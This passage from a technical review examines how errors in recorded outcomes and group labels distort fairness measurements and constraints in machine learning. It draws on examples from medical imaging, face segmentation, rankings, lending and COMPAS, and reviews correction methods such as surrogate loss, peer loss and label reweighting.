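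Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the design could not separate a biased classifier from biased data. The training and test images came from a random split of the same collections, so any label errors would affect both. A classifier that had learned doctors' errors could then appear fair when tested against the same errors, and a fair classifier could appear biased because it would disagree with the wrong labels. When radiologists checked a sample from CheXpert, one of the three collections, the automatic "no finding" label had an F1 score of only 0.76.

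The point about a fair classifier is correct, but it does not explain the X-ray results of Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues. Suppose a group has 100 sick and 100 healthy patients, doctors miss the disease in 20 of the sick ones, and a classifier diagnoses all 200 correctly. The records show 80 sick patients and 120 healthy ones, so the classifier appears to underdiagnose nobody and overdiagnose 20 of the 120. In the X-ray results, under-served groups instead had more underdiagnosis and less overdiagnosis. If doctors miss disease more often in these groups and a classifier copies them, the test counts the shared misses as correct predictions, and the true gap is probably larger than the measured one. Copying is plausible, since Ceccon and colleagues found that chest X-rays reveal a patient's sex almost perfectly.

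Bernhardt and colleagues make a stronger argument based on how disease rates differ between groups. In CheXpert, 7% of white women over 40 have the label "no finding", compared with 15% of those under 40. For Black women the figures are 9% and 21%. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used a single cut-off for everyone. If a group has a larger share of healthy patients, its members tend to get higher "no finding" scores, and more of them pass the cut-off whether they are sick or not. So even if every label is correct, underdiagnosis rises and overdiagnosis falls in that group, which is the observed pattern.

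Another result in the original study fits this explanation. Among patients whom the classifier called healthy, women and younger people were less likely to be ill than men and older people. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attribute this to differences in how common disease is. Such differences explain why the two measures can favour opposite groups, but the missed diagnoses can still harm patients.

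The remedy depends on the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues say developers can correct for different disease rates by reweighting the data or adjusting cut-offs, but systematic label errors require experts to relabel the images. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object to separate cut-offs because small groups give unreliable estimates and combining attributes quickly increases the number of cut-offs. Matching both error rates may also require deliberately making predictions worse for some groups. Neither team tested a fairness constraint.

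Similar gaps have also appeared in newer models that learn from images and text together. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found a difference of about 20 percentage points in the underdiagnosis rate between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 in MIMIC. Underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis again moved in opposite directions. The study used the same "no finding" label, so identifying the cause would require a test set with reliable diagnoses for every group.

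### Images with alternative annotations

For ordinary photographs, better labels can come from simply checking the images again more carefully. CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photos, records attributes such as whether the person's mouth is slightly open, and other researchers have published a cleaned version of that label. Adriaensen and colleagues found that training on the cleaned labels instead of the originals improved the F1 score by about 10% when both classifiers were tested on the cleaned labels. Errors in the original labels were related to whether the person was smiling, had high cheekbones or appeared in a blurry picture. Correcting for all three at once worked much better than correcting for any one of them, so an audit that looks at only one attribute can miss much of the error.

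In image segmentation, the label is a mask that marks which pixels belong to an object, such as a skin lesion. Annotators can draw the outline too tightly, which labels true positive pixels as negative, or too loosely, which does the reverse. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, studied three datasets in which they could compare the training masks with better ones:

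- Faces: 30,000 photographs. They shrank the masks of a chosen share of the women and left the men's alone.
- Cells: microscope images with two real annotation styles, one tight and one loose. They tinted some images to create an artificial second group and gave a share of it the loose style.
- Skin lesions: 2,394 images, each with masks from two to five annotators. They gave a share of the images of darker skin masks from annotators who draw loosely.

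Parikh and colleagues measured accuracy by overlap, the area shared by the predicted and reference masks divided by the total area they cover. When half of the women's masks were too small, the measured gap in overlap between men and women was 11.4 percentage points, while the true gap was 5.5. When three-quarters were too small, the measured gap fell to 10.0 points, but the true gap rose to 17.0. An auditor who had only the faulty masks would have concluded that fairness had improved, though the true gap had tripled. When half of the women's masks were too large, the measured gap was 8.3 points and the true gap was 1.7. Parikh and colleagues write that shrinking the masks at this level makes the measured gap too small, but their figures for 50% show it too large.

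Unlike the health studies, this one also tested fairness penalties during training. The penalties discouraged gaps between groups in pixel-level true and false positive rates (equalised odds) or in the average predicted probability that a pixel belongs to the object (demographic parity). The table gives the average overlap and the gap between groups, both measured against the better masks.

| Data | No penalty | Equalised odds | Demographic parity | Both |
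|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, half of women's masks shrunk | 93.1% / 5.5 points | 93.0% / 5.7 | 93.0% / 5.6 | 92.8% / 5.8 |
| Cells | 91.2% / 4.4 points | 91.9% / 3.6 | 92.0% / 3.4 | 91.9% / 3.5 |
| Skin lesions, half of darker-skin masks replaced | 81.7% / 19.6 points | 79.8% / 13.9 | 79.6% / 13.6 | 79.9% / 13.1 |

Fairness constraints did not close the gap, as Parikh and colleagues conclude, but the penalties narrowed it by about a fifth for cells and about a third for skin lesions. They made almost no difference for faces. For skin lesions, average overlap fell by about two points while the gap shrank, which is possible only if the results for lighter skin worsened by at least that much. As in the lender's case, some of the harm from one group's labels moved to the other group.

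The skin data are the most realistic of the three because real annotators drew all the masks, but the researchers decided which group got the loose masks. Before they replaced any masks, the confident predictions of a model trained on the data differed from the annotators' masks over 13.9% of the lesion area for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin. The gap could mean the masks for darker skin contain more errors, or only that lesions are harder to outline on darker skin.

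### Rankings with guessed group membership

An employer or a search engine may not have data on the gender or race of the people it ranks, so auditors sometimes use software to guess them from names or addresses. These guesses, called "proxy labels", describe a person's group rather than the outcome. *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* (Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of four job applicants ranked in the order Bob, Charles, Alicia, Clair, with both men ahead of both women. If the software takes Charles for a woman and Clair for a man, the apparent men are first and last. Across all pairs of an apparent man and an apparent woman, each gender is then ahead equally often, so the ranking looks perfectly fair.

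Ghazimatin and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, an auditor cannot tell a perfectly fair ranking from a maximally unfair one. Suppose the software labels everyone with a score in the top half as a woman and everyone else as a man. The auditor sees the same data whether the labels are all correct, so that every woman ranks above every man, or scores are unrelated to gender and the software bases its labels on the score.

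An auditor can recover the true gap by assuming the errors follow one of two patterns. The gap is the share of random mixed pairs in which the man ranks above the woman, minus the share in which the woman ranks above the man. In one example, there are equal numbers of men and women, and the software misclassifies 10% of each group.

- If errors are unrelated to rank among people of the same true gender, they shrink the gap: measured gap = 0.8 × true gap. A measured gap of 40 percentage points means a true gap of 50.
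- If rank depends on gender only through the guess, for example because the ranking system uses the same software, the measured gap is too large: true gap = 0.8 × measured gap. The same 40 points mean a true gap of 32.

The factor of 0.8 is one minus the sum of the two error rates, as in the conversion formulas for wrong outcomes. The auditor has to know which pattern applies as well as how often the software is wrong, because the two corrections go in opposite directions. Ghazimatin and colleagues study only how to measure fairness and do not test a fairness constraint.

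## Errors in the recorded group instead of the recorded outcome

A dataset can record every outcome correctly and still put people in the wrong group, so a fairness constraint compares the wrong sets of people. Lamy and colleagues address this kind of error in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* and give two reasons why it happens. Some people conceal their group on a form because they fear discrimination, and an organisation that publishes data may change some entries at random to protect privacy.

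If the organisation flips each person's group with probability ρ, seeing the published entry can shift the odds on that person's true group by a factor of at most (1 − ρ) / ρ, which is 5.7 when ρ is 15%. Differential privacy, the standard definition of this kind of protection, uses the natural logarithm of this factor, here 1.73.

### Why the measured gap shrinks

In this section, let α be the share of people recorded in Group 1 who really belong to Group 2, and β the share of people recorded in Group 2 who really belong to Group 1. Suppose the errors strike at random within each true group, and the classifier does not use the recorded group to make predictions. If it gives positive predictions to a share p₁ of Group 1 and p₂ of Group 2, an auditor will measure

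measured p₁ = (1 − α) × p₁ + α × p₂

measured p₂ = β × p₁ + (1 − β) × p₂

Subtracting one line from the other gives

measured gap = (1 − α − β) × true gap

If two groups are the same size and 15% of the group labels in each are flipped, α and β are both 0.15. A true demographic parity gap of 0.20 is then measured as 0.14. A developer who wants a true gap of at most 0.05 has to set the tolerance at 0.035, but doesn't need to change anything else about the training.

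When the groups differ in size, α and β no longer equal the flip rates. The table shows the gap an auditor would measure if the true gap were 20 percentage points.

| Minority's share of the population | Errors | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% of each group | 14 points |
| 20% | 15% of each group | 11 points |
| 10% | 20% of the minority recorded as majority | 20 points |
| 10% | 20% of the majority recorded as minority | 7 points |

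When members of a small minority conceal their group, the measured gap barely changes, because a few extra people make little difference to a large majority. Misrecording majority members as minority members distorts the gap more, because they make up a large share of the minority's records.

The equal opportunity gap shrinks in the same way, but α and β are now calculated only among people with a positive label. In the example with equal-sized groups and 15% flips, suppose half of Group 1 and a fifth of Group 2 are positive. About 7% of the positives recorded in Group 1 really belong to Group 2, and 31% of those recorded in Group 2 really belong to Group 1. The gap therefore shrinks to 63% of its true size instead of 70%.

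Predictive parity is harder to correct because the relevant shares are those among people the classifier flags, and these change with every classifier. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2020) handles this by estimating the numerator and denominator of each ratio separately. The method also covers more than two groups. With three groups, random errors still cannot widen the largest gap, but they can create a gap between two groups with equal true rates if members of the third group are often recorded as members of one of them.

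### Tests of a tighter tolerance

Lamy and colleagues tested the correction with a version of the reductions method and a demographic parity constraint. In the COMPAS data they flipped 15% of defendants' recorded race, as a privacy-minded publisher might. In data on 3,738 black and white law students they moved 20% of one group into the other and nobody in the opposite direction, to imitate concealment. (Their account of this case gets the reliable records the wrong way round. If minority students hide their race, the entries that say "minority" are the trustworthy ones.)

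Training on the wrong groups with the original tolerance produced true gaps above that tolerance. Tightening the tolerance brought the gaps close to the target and lowered accuracy only slightly compared with training on the correct groups. Attempting to repair the group entries before training lowered accuracy much more on COMPAS. On the law school data, this alternative was also sensitive to small mistakes in the assumed error rate, whereas the tightened tolerance was not. Each result is an average of only three runs, and in the main comparisons the developer knows the error rates exactly.

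A tighter tolerance also needs more data. When 15% of group labels are flipped, a sampling error of one point in the measured gap becomes an error of 1.4 points in the estimated true gap.

These experiments include no unconstrained classifier, but the formula shows how one would compare. If it already meets the tolerance on the recorded groups, the constraint changes nothing. Otherwise, the constraint lowers the measured gap and so lowers the true gap in proportion. With enough data and random group errors, the constraint therefore cannot widen the gap it targets, even if it is not corrected for those errors.

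Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, prove a similar guarantee for the method of Hardt, Price and Srebro, which adjusts decisions separately for each group. They assume that the developer chooses the adjustment using group labels that contain errors but applies it using correct ones. The true gap in each error rate is then at most α + β times the original gap, where α and β are shares of the people who have the relevant outcome. If the groups have equal sizes and base rates, and 15% of group labels are flipped, the adjustment removes at least 70% of the gap.

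### How this differs from errors in the outcome

Errors in the recorded group mix people from the two groups, so each group's measured rate is an average of both groups' true rates, which brings the measured rates closer together. Errors in the recorded outcome mix people with positive and negative true outcomes within one group, so they pull that group's measured true positive rate towards its own false positive rate, regardless of the other group's rates.

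| | Random errors in the group | Random errors in the outcome, at different rates in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity, true gap of zero | Measured gap is zero | Measured gap can be large |
| Equal opportunity, true gap above zero | Measured gap is smaller, in the same direction | Measured gap can be larger, smaller, zero or reversed |
| Demographic parity | Measured gap is smaller | Measured gap is correct |

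Demographic parity, the safest measure when recorded outcomes are wrong, therefore loses that advantage when recorded groups are wrong. Results for one kind of error do not carry over to the other. In *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates*, Prost, Awasthi and colleagues (2021) bound the error in a measured fairness gap when a variable other than the outcome or the group is noisy. They say their analysis can include outcome errors but that group errors are "not directly comparable".

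### When group errors are not random

Errors in the recorded group can also widen the measured gap if they are related to the decision. US lenders usually may not ask car loan applicants about their race, so regulators have guessed it from surnames and addresses. One such analysis supported a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics found that the method tends to exaggerate disparities. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) use an invented town with 100 people from each of two races to show how this can happen.

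A rich neighbourhood has 70 people from the advantaged race and 30 from the disadvantaged one, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. The regulator assigns everyone the majority race of their neighbourhood. If the lender approves everybody in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, the true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points, but the regulator measures 100. The measured gap is larger because the people assigned to the wrong race are the disadvantaged people who were approved and the advantaged people who were rejected.

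In a second example, the lender favours the disadvantaged race by 10 points within each neighbourhood. Overall approval rates are 55% for the advantaged race and 45% for the disadvantaged one, but the regulator measures 73% and 27%. Suppose the lender satisfies the constraint by equalising the two neighbourhoods' approval rates while keeping the 10-point difference within each. The true gap then changes from 10 points in favour of the advantaged race to about 8 points in favour of the disadvantaged one.

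Chen and colleagues tested this kind of guess on real mortgage applications, using only location to infer race. They found that it generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended heavily on how confident the regulator had to be before assigning a race. The rankings with guessed genders, discussed earlier, also showed that some errors shrink a gap and others exaggerate it.

Awasthi and colleagues give a case in which the adjusted classifier is worse than the original. Two equal-sized groups have equal base rates, the classifier makes no false positives, and its true positive rates are 65% in Group 1 and 60% in Group 2. The only errors in the recorded group affect Group 1's rejected positives, 15% of whom (about 5% of all Group 1's positives) are recorded as Group 2. Group 1's measured true positive rate rises to 69% and Group 2's falls to 57%, so a gap of 5 points looks like one of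 almost 12. To close the measured gap, the method rejects 17% of the people in Group 1 whom the classifier would have accepted. Group 1's actual true positive rate drops to 54%, which leaves a gap of 6 points in Group 2's favour.

A developer who doesn't know how the errors arose can still guard against the worst case. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, bound the true violation when a classifier is fair only on the recorded groups, and propose training methods that guarantee fairness on the true ones. Such guarantees have to be conservative because they cover the worst case. If 15% of the people recorded in each group don't belong there, and the errors can follow any pattern, a measured gap of zero could hide a gap of roughly 30 points between the true groups, though it could hide none if the errors were random.

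### Did constrained classifiers do worse than unconstrained ones?

Most tests flip groups at random, which is the favourable case. In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) flipped the recorded sex of 10% to 90% of people in four datasets, trained 14 classifiers, and measured fairness with the correct sex. Two methods that adjust decisions after training were less fair than all the others, including the unconstrained classifiers, but they were already the least fair without any flips. One of the two stayed unfair at every noise level in every dataset. The reductions method and a simple reweighting of the training data did well throughout, though neither allows for group errors. Methods designed to tolerate such errors were not consistently better.

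This robustness is weaker evidence for the constraints than it seems. With half the entries flipped, recorded sex is random and no constraint can use it, yet most of the constrained classifiers still looked fair. This is probably because most of them ignore sex when predicting, while the unconstrained ones used it as a feature. Ghosh and colleagues also average the signed gaps in true and false positive rates, so two gaps in opposite directions can cancel.

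More recent work finds that random errors weaken fairness methods. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, a 2025 paper that compares groups by how well a score ranks their members, reports that in three datasets existing methods became less fair as more group labels were flipped. In *FairSplit* (2026), a training method that penalises dependence between predictions and group, flipping 30% of the group labels in the CelebA photographs eliminated the method's entire gain. A penalty is more fragile than a strict constraint because it shrinks along with the measured gap, while the reward for accuracy stays the same. Random flips remain the usual test. For example, *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) flips 20% of the training group labels in Adult and keeps the test labels for group clean.

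Two other studies used errors that were not simple flips. Awasthi and colleagues guessed the gender of 1,885 people from personality scores, got 40% wrong, and used the guesses to adjust classifiers that predict drug use. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi let an adversary choose whose group to change. In COMPAS, they changed the recorded gender of 3.5% of defendants, roughly the smallest share that could make a classifier with a parity ratio of 90% appear to fall below 78%. The parity ratio, which Wu and colleagues also used, is 100% when the groups have equal rates of positive predictions. All results in the table use the correct groups.

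| Test | Group errors | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FairSplit*, CelebA, demographic parity gap | 10% flipped | 53 points | 28 points |
| | 30% flipped | 53 points | 53 points |
| Awasthi and colleagues, amphetamines, TPR / FPR gap | 40% wrong guesses | 8.5 / 10.6 points | 7.6 / 6.5 points |
| Awasthi and colleagues, cannabis, TPR / FPR gap | 40% wrong guesses | 9.2 / 5.2 points | 9.1 / 7.3 points |
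| Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, COMPAS, parity ratio | 3.5%, chosen by an adversary | 80% | 91–92% |
| Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, simulated data, parity ratio | 5%, chosen by an adversary | 80%, accuracy 100% | 80%, accuracy 80% |

The FPR gap for cannabis grew, but Awasthi and colleagues found that it also grew when they used people's real gender, and they attribute this to the small sample. In the COMPAS row, a method built for adversarial errors lowered accuracy from 67% to about 60%. In the last row, the constrained classifier did clear harm. It used the earlier correction by Celis, Huang and colleagues, which assumes random errors, on data where the unconstrained classifier already met the fairness target. The correction lowered accuracy by 20 points on average, with wide variation between runs, and did not improve fairness.

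In one case on real records, a constraint made the gap itself worse. When Awasthi and colleagues changed the recorded group only for people the original classifier had misclassified, the true gap on Adult rose sharply even at moderate error rates, and their guarantee failed. Such errors could arise in practice if the same features cause mistakes in both the classifier and the software that guesses people's groups.

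## Tests of methods that correct for label errors

A developer who suspects that labels are wrong can try to correct for the errors before or during training. Every correction method needs information from outside the data, because different patterns of error can produce the same dataset.

Suppose the only feature is a test result, high or low. In Group A, 80% of people with a high result and 20% of people with a low one have a positive label. In Group B, the shares are 60% and 15%. All the labels could be correct, with B's members positive less often, or the groups could be identical, with a quarter of B's true positives mislabeled as negative. Both explanations fit these figures exactly, so more records of the same kind cannot show which is correct, a difficulty statisticians call an identification problem. Zhang and colleagues, whose method needs the noise rates, acknowledge that estimating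 them is impossible in general without further information or assumptions.

### Methods that need the noise rates

Ordinary training minimises a loss, a penalty for disagreeing with the recorded label. Wang and colleagues replace it with a surrogate loss from earlier work on noisy labels. Let L₊ be the loss a prediction would incur if the person were positive, and L₋ the loss if the person were negative. With each group's own flip rates e₊ and e₋, the surrogate loss is

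for a positive label: [(1 − e₋) × L₊ − e₊ × L₋] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

for a negative label: [(1 − e₊) × L₋ − e₋ × L₊] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

A true positive keeps its label with probability 1 − e₊ and loses it with probability e₊. Averaging the two lines with these weights cancels the L₋ terms and leaves

L₊ × [(1 − e₊)(1 − e₋) − e₊ × e₋] / (1 − e₊ − e₋) = L₊

which is the loss on the true label. The same argument works for true negatives.

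The correction is right on average but makes individual records very influential. If a mistake normally adds 1 to the loss and 30% of labels are flipped in each direction, the corrected loss is 1.75 for disagreeing with a label and −0.75 for agreeing with it. In the main Adult experiment, men's flip rates add up to 90%, so the corrected loss is 6.5 for disagreeing with a man's positive label and −5.5 for agreeing with it.

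The alternative, group-weighted peer loss, needs only the sum of the two flip rates:

[loss on a person's own label − α × loss on a random pairing] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

Random pairing compares the prediction for one member of the group with the label of another, so always predicting the more common label gives a classifier no advantage. If half the group is truly positive, α is 1 and the result is the true error rate minus one half. In the earlier example of Group B, 30% of labels are wrong in each direction and the classifier's true error rate is 20%. Its predictions disagree with 38% of the recorded labels and 50% of the randomly paired ones, a difference of −12 points. Dividing that by 0.4 gives −30 points, which equals the true error rate of 20% minus 50%. For unbalanced groups, Wang and colleagues choose α by trial and error.

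Both methods also use corrected fairness constraints that depend on the faulty Lemma 1. *A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias* (Anchlia and Choi) also points out that the lemma needs an independence assumption that may not hold. In the earlier example of a false gap between Group B and a clean Group A, the measured TPR gap is 18 points but the "corrected" gap is 25, so the constraint pushes harder than an uncorrected one to close a gap that does not exist. Menon and colleagues' inverse formulas would give a gap of zero. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a correct loss combined with incorrect constraints.

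### Estimating the noise rates

Developers rarely know the flip rates, so Wang and colleagues also estimate them by confident learning, a technique for finding suspicious labels. It has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the recorded labels and use it to predict each person's chance of being positive.
2. In each group, set a bar for "positive" at the average predicted chance among people with a positive label. Set a bar for "negative" in the same way.
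3. Treat anyone who clears the positive bar as truly positive and anyone who clears the negative bar as truly negative, whatever their label.
4. Scale the counts to match the number of people with each label, and calculate the flip rates from them.

Confident learning can mistake a surprising but correct label for an error. Suppose 300 people in Blum and Stangl's model have correct labels, half of them are above the boundary, and the natural error rate is one third. A good classifier gives those above the boundary a 67% chance of being positive and the others 33%. The average among people with a positive label is 56%, which confident learning uses as its threshold for positives, so it counts the 50 true negatives above the boundary as mislabeled. It makes the same mistake with the 50 true positives below the boundary, and so estimates that a third of the labels in each class are wrong, when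 none are. It will also find more "errors" in whichever group the features predict less well.

Wang and colleagues prove that the extra loss from wrong estimates is at most proportional to the error in those estimates. They add that enough data will make this error small, but in the example above the error stays at 33 points no matter how many people are in the data.

Other methods use confident learning to remove records that seem mislabeled. In *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023) report that their version found biased labels in hate speech data and outperformed competing methods.

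### Results with surrogate and peer loss

The table gives the violation of equalised odds and then accuracy, both measured on the original labels. All the classifiers are constrained, and "no correction" is the noisy-label baseline described earlier.

| Dataset and number of groups | No correction | Surrogate loss, true rates | Surrogate loss, estimated rates | Peer loss, true rates | Peer loss, estimated rates |
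|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 2 | 8.36% / 76.1% | 1.46% / 81.2% | 1.39% / 76.0% | 1.18% / 77.0% | 1.69% / 75.1% |
| COMPAS arrests, 2 | 2.98% / 60.7% | 0.54% / 61.7% | 0.36% / 62.3% | 1.78% / 63.8% | 1.05% / 65.3% |
| COMPAS arrests, 4 | 12.93% / 53.7% | 0.88% / 65.7% | 2.48% / 58.8% | 1.36% / 60.3% | 1.40% / 57.6% |
| COMPAS violent offences, 4 | 7.16% / 52.2% | 4.81% / 53.1% | 7.76% / 55.4% | 2.06% / 55.6% | 0.68% / 52.7% |
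| German Credit, 2 | 2.68% / 70.5% | 11.79% / 68.5% | 11.08% / 71.5% | 0.00% / 70.0% | 1.64% / 70.5% |
| Law School, 2 | 2.74% / 90.2% | 0.36% / 90.3% | 1.98% / 89.9% | 0.03% / 90.3% | 0.57% / 90.3% |

The fairness violation fell in most cases. The clearest success was on COMPAS with four groups, where the surrogate loss with true noise rates also raised accuracy by 12 points.

Some of the low violations may come from classifiers that predict the same outcome for nearly everyone. A classifier that always predicts the more common outcome satisfies equalised odds perfectly, and it would be right about 76% of the time on Adult and 70% on German Credit. Three of the four corrected classifiers on Adult have about the same accuracy. On German Credit, the peer-loss classifier with a violation of exactly zero has an accuracy of 70.0%, so it probably predicts good credit for nearly everyone.

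On German Credit, the surrogate loss more than quadrupled the fairness violation. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the high variance of such a small dataset. The noise rates were the same as on Adult, so the same extreme loss values applied to only 800 training records.

The surrogate loss also did badly when there was little noise. With 10% of women's labels flipped in Adult, it raised the violation from 3.9% to 5.2%, and with 20% flipped it made almost no difference. It cut the violation from 7.2% to 3.6% with 30% flipped, and from 5.1% to 1.1% with 40% flipped. Peer loss reduced the violation at all four noise levels.

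When Wang and colleagues applied both methods to Adult without adding noise, the violation rose from 0.47% to 3.51% with surrogate loss and 3.76% with peer loss. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0% and 81.2%, respectively. On unaltered COMPAS arrest labels, the violation fell from 4.46% to 2.90% and 1.85%, and accuracy again fell somewhat. These results don't support their suggestion that COMPAS may contain more human bias than Adult, because they measured the violations on the labels whose bias is in question. Their warning that correcting accurate labels could increase inequality is better supported.

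### A penalty for unequal calibration

Zhang and colleagues also need the noise rates, but they aim for equal calibration. They add a training penalty that measures how much information a person's group adds about the true label once the score is known. If the group adds none, the score is equally calibrated across groups. With two classes, they prove that the average calibration gap is at most 0.71 times the square root of this amount.

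The method estimates the penalty by training two small models alongside the classifier. One predicts the true label from the score, and the other from the score and the group. The more the second model outperforms the first, the larger the penalty. Since the true labels are missing, the method uses the noise rates to correct the losses, much as the surrogate loss does.

The table shows the AUC and the calibration gap on true labels when one group's labels contain errors. The first two columns of results use the same standard loss. Income is census data with earnings grouped into bands. In Crime, the task is to predict a community's violent crime rate.

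| Dataset | Noisy labels, no penalty | Noisy labels, with penalty | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 89.9% / 2.9 points | 90.3% / 1.6 points | 91.9% / 1.3 points |
| Income | 73.1% / 4.0 points | 73.6% / 3.3 points | 85.4% / 0.3 points |
| Law School | 58.1% / 10.8 points | 70.8% / 7.2 points | 83.8% / 1.8 points |
| Crime | 74.1% / 7.5 points | 74.8% / 6.5 points | 82.5% / 4.6 points |

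The penalty helped on every dataset, but it came close to the result with correct labels only on Adult. The conditions were also favourable, because Zhang and colleagues gave the method the true noise rates and chose its settings using a validation set with correct labels. With estimated rates, the penalty still generally reduced the gap, but performance improved less.

They also combined the penalty with six other losses, with mixed results. On Income, adding it to peer loss widened the gap from 3.0 to 5.4 points. The model with the smallest gap on Law School, 5.0 points, had an AUC of 26%, so it ranked students far worse than random guessing would. Wang and colleagues' group-weighted peer loss, which targets equalised odds, left a calibration gap of 3.5 points on Adult, slightly more than ordinary training did.

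### Methods that assume what correct labels look like

Instead of estimating noise rates, a developer can assume that the correct labels would satisfy some fairness measure. Jiang and Nachum (2020), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, imagine a person who means to label accurately but is biased against some groups. They assume that the biased labels are as close to the correct ones as the amount of bias allows. If correct labels would satisfy demographic parity, this implies that

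true odds of a positive label = w × observed odds

with a single factor w for each group. The algorithm finds w by repeated training:

1. Start with w = 1 for every group and train a classifier.
2. Compare each group's rate of positive predictions with the overall rate.
3. Raise w for groups whose rate is too low, and lower it for groups whose rate is too high.
4. Give people with a positive label the weight w / (1 + w) and people with a negative label the weight 1 / (1 + w), then retrain and return to step 2.

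Jiang and Nachum's method reweights the training examples without changing their labels. They prove that, with the right weights, training on the biased labels is equivalent to training on the true ones, although with a different mix of people in the data.

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl analyse a simpler version that weights B's positive labels only once, so that the ratio of positive to negative labels matches A's. In the earlier example, with 900 people in A and 300 in B, 40% of B's positives were mislabeled. That left 90 positive and 210 negative labels, so each positive label gets a weight of 2.33. Above the boundary, the 60 positive labels then count as 140, more than the 90 negative ones. Below it, the 30 positive labels count as 70, still fewer than the 120 negative ones. The most accurate rule on the weighted data is therefore the best classifier again.

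Now suppose the labels are correct and only a quarter of B is above the boundary. Jiang and Nachum's algorithm keeps raising w because B's rate of positive predictions is lower than A's. To reach A's rate of 50%, the classifier must accept 75 of the 225 people below B's boundary, which lowers accuracy in B from 67% to 58%. The one-step version changes no decisions here, because it counts each of B's positive labels only 1.4 times.

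A single factor can also be wrong when the groups really are equal. In the example at the start of this section, a quarter of B's positives lost their label at random. Raising a positive rate from 60% back to 80% requires a w of 2.67, but raising one from 15% back to 20% requires only 1.42.

Anchlia and Choi tested the reweighting and their own method on synthetic data with known true labels. Their method assumes that the true label is independent of the group and that each group has its own label errors. It fits a probabilistic model to estimate each person's chance of being truly positive from their features, group and recorded label, then gives a positive label to anyone above 50%. The table shows accuracy and the equalised odds gap, both measured against the true labels.

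| Training | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels, no constraint | 60.6% / 51 points | 72.2% / 41 points | 71.9% / 47 points |
| Recorded labels, equalised odds | 66.2% / 14 points | 75.9% / 9 points | 75.8% / 12 points |
| Recorded labels, Jiang and Nachum's weights | 60.2% / 6 points | 70.9% / 11 points | 70.0% / 9 points |
| Inferred labels, no constraint | 72.0% / 23 points | 79.8% / 14 points | 81.4% / 15 points |
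| Inferred labels, equalised odds | 70.9% / 6 points | 79.3% / 6 points | 80.9% / 6 points |
| True labels, no constraint | 72.1% / 21 points | 79.8% / 13 points | 81.3% / 15 points |

Jiang and Nachum's weights closed most of the gap but recovered none of the lost accuracy. The inferred labels were almost as good as the true ones. The table also shows that imposing equalised odds on the wrong labels, without correction, improved both accuracy and fairness in all three datasets. The synthetic data come from the work that introduced the probabilistic model, so they probably satisfy the model's assumption that the groups have equal base rates.

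The inferred labels also made audits more accurate. With 10 features, the classifier trained on true labels had a gap of 21 points. The measured gap was 13 points using the recorded labels and 19 using the inferred ones.

The evidence from real data is much weaker. Anchlia and Choi report that their inferred labels match 97% of the recorded labels in Adult and 98% in COMPAS, and conclude that developers can use them confidently. This agreement does not show that the method corrects errors, since a method that changed nothing would match 100%. The inferred labels in Adult also cannot satisfy the assumption behind them, because the recorded shares of men and women with high incomes differ by about 20 points, and changing 3% of all labels could narrow that gap by only about 8 points.

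Sulaiman and Roy also assume demographic parity in GFLC, a method that flips suspicious labels before training. Each person's score combines three things:

- how unsure a preliminary classifier is about the person (weight 0.2)
- how much the person's label differs from those of the 10 most similar people (weight 0.6)
- how far flipping the label would bring the groups' shares of positive labels together (weight 0.2)

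The method first strengthens links within tight clusters of similar people and weakens links between clusters. It then compares neighbours and flips the highest-scoring labels until each group's share of positives is within 5% of the overall share.

Sulaiman and Roy tested GFLC on a million bank account applications, about 1.15% of them fraudulent. They shuffled the applicants' ages and then flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels of those recorded as 50 or older. GFLC achieved AUCs of 87%, 84% and 80%, compared with 81%, 78% and 75% for Fair-OBNC, an earlier relabeling method. It also kept the two age groups' rates of positive predictions almost equal.

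Shuffling the ages guarantees that the true labels satisfy demographic parity, so the test doesn't cover cases where they violate it. It also means any classifier that ignores age will treat the two groups alike. The test compares one fixed version of GFLC with the average of 50 random settings of Fair-OBNC, and includes no classifier trained without correction.

GFLC's rule for how many labels to flip can even make correct labels wrong. Suppose the age groups are the same size, 5% of the older group's labels are wrong, and all of the younger group's are correct. About 6% of older applicants then have a fraud label, compared with 1.15% of younger ones. To bring both shares close to the average, GFLC must raise the younger group's share to 3.4%, which would make two-thirds of that group's fraud labels false.

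A developer who has a specific error in mind can describe it directly, as Adriaensen and colleagues did for the CelebA photographs. Their correction achieved part of the improvement that the cleaned labels did.

### Several labels for each person

When several people label each case, their disagreements give some information about errors. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) studies whether combining the labels makes them fairer.

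A majority vote can make a shared bias worse. Suppose annotators guess independently, each giving a positive label to 55% of one group and 45% of the other. The gap between the groups is 10 percentage points with one annotator, 19 with a majority vote of five, and 39 with a majority vote of 25. Singer and colleagues proved a general upper limit on this growth and observed the growth in simulations with fewer than 15 annotators.

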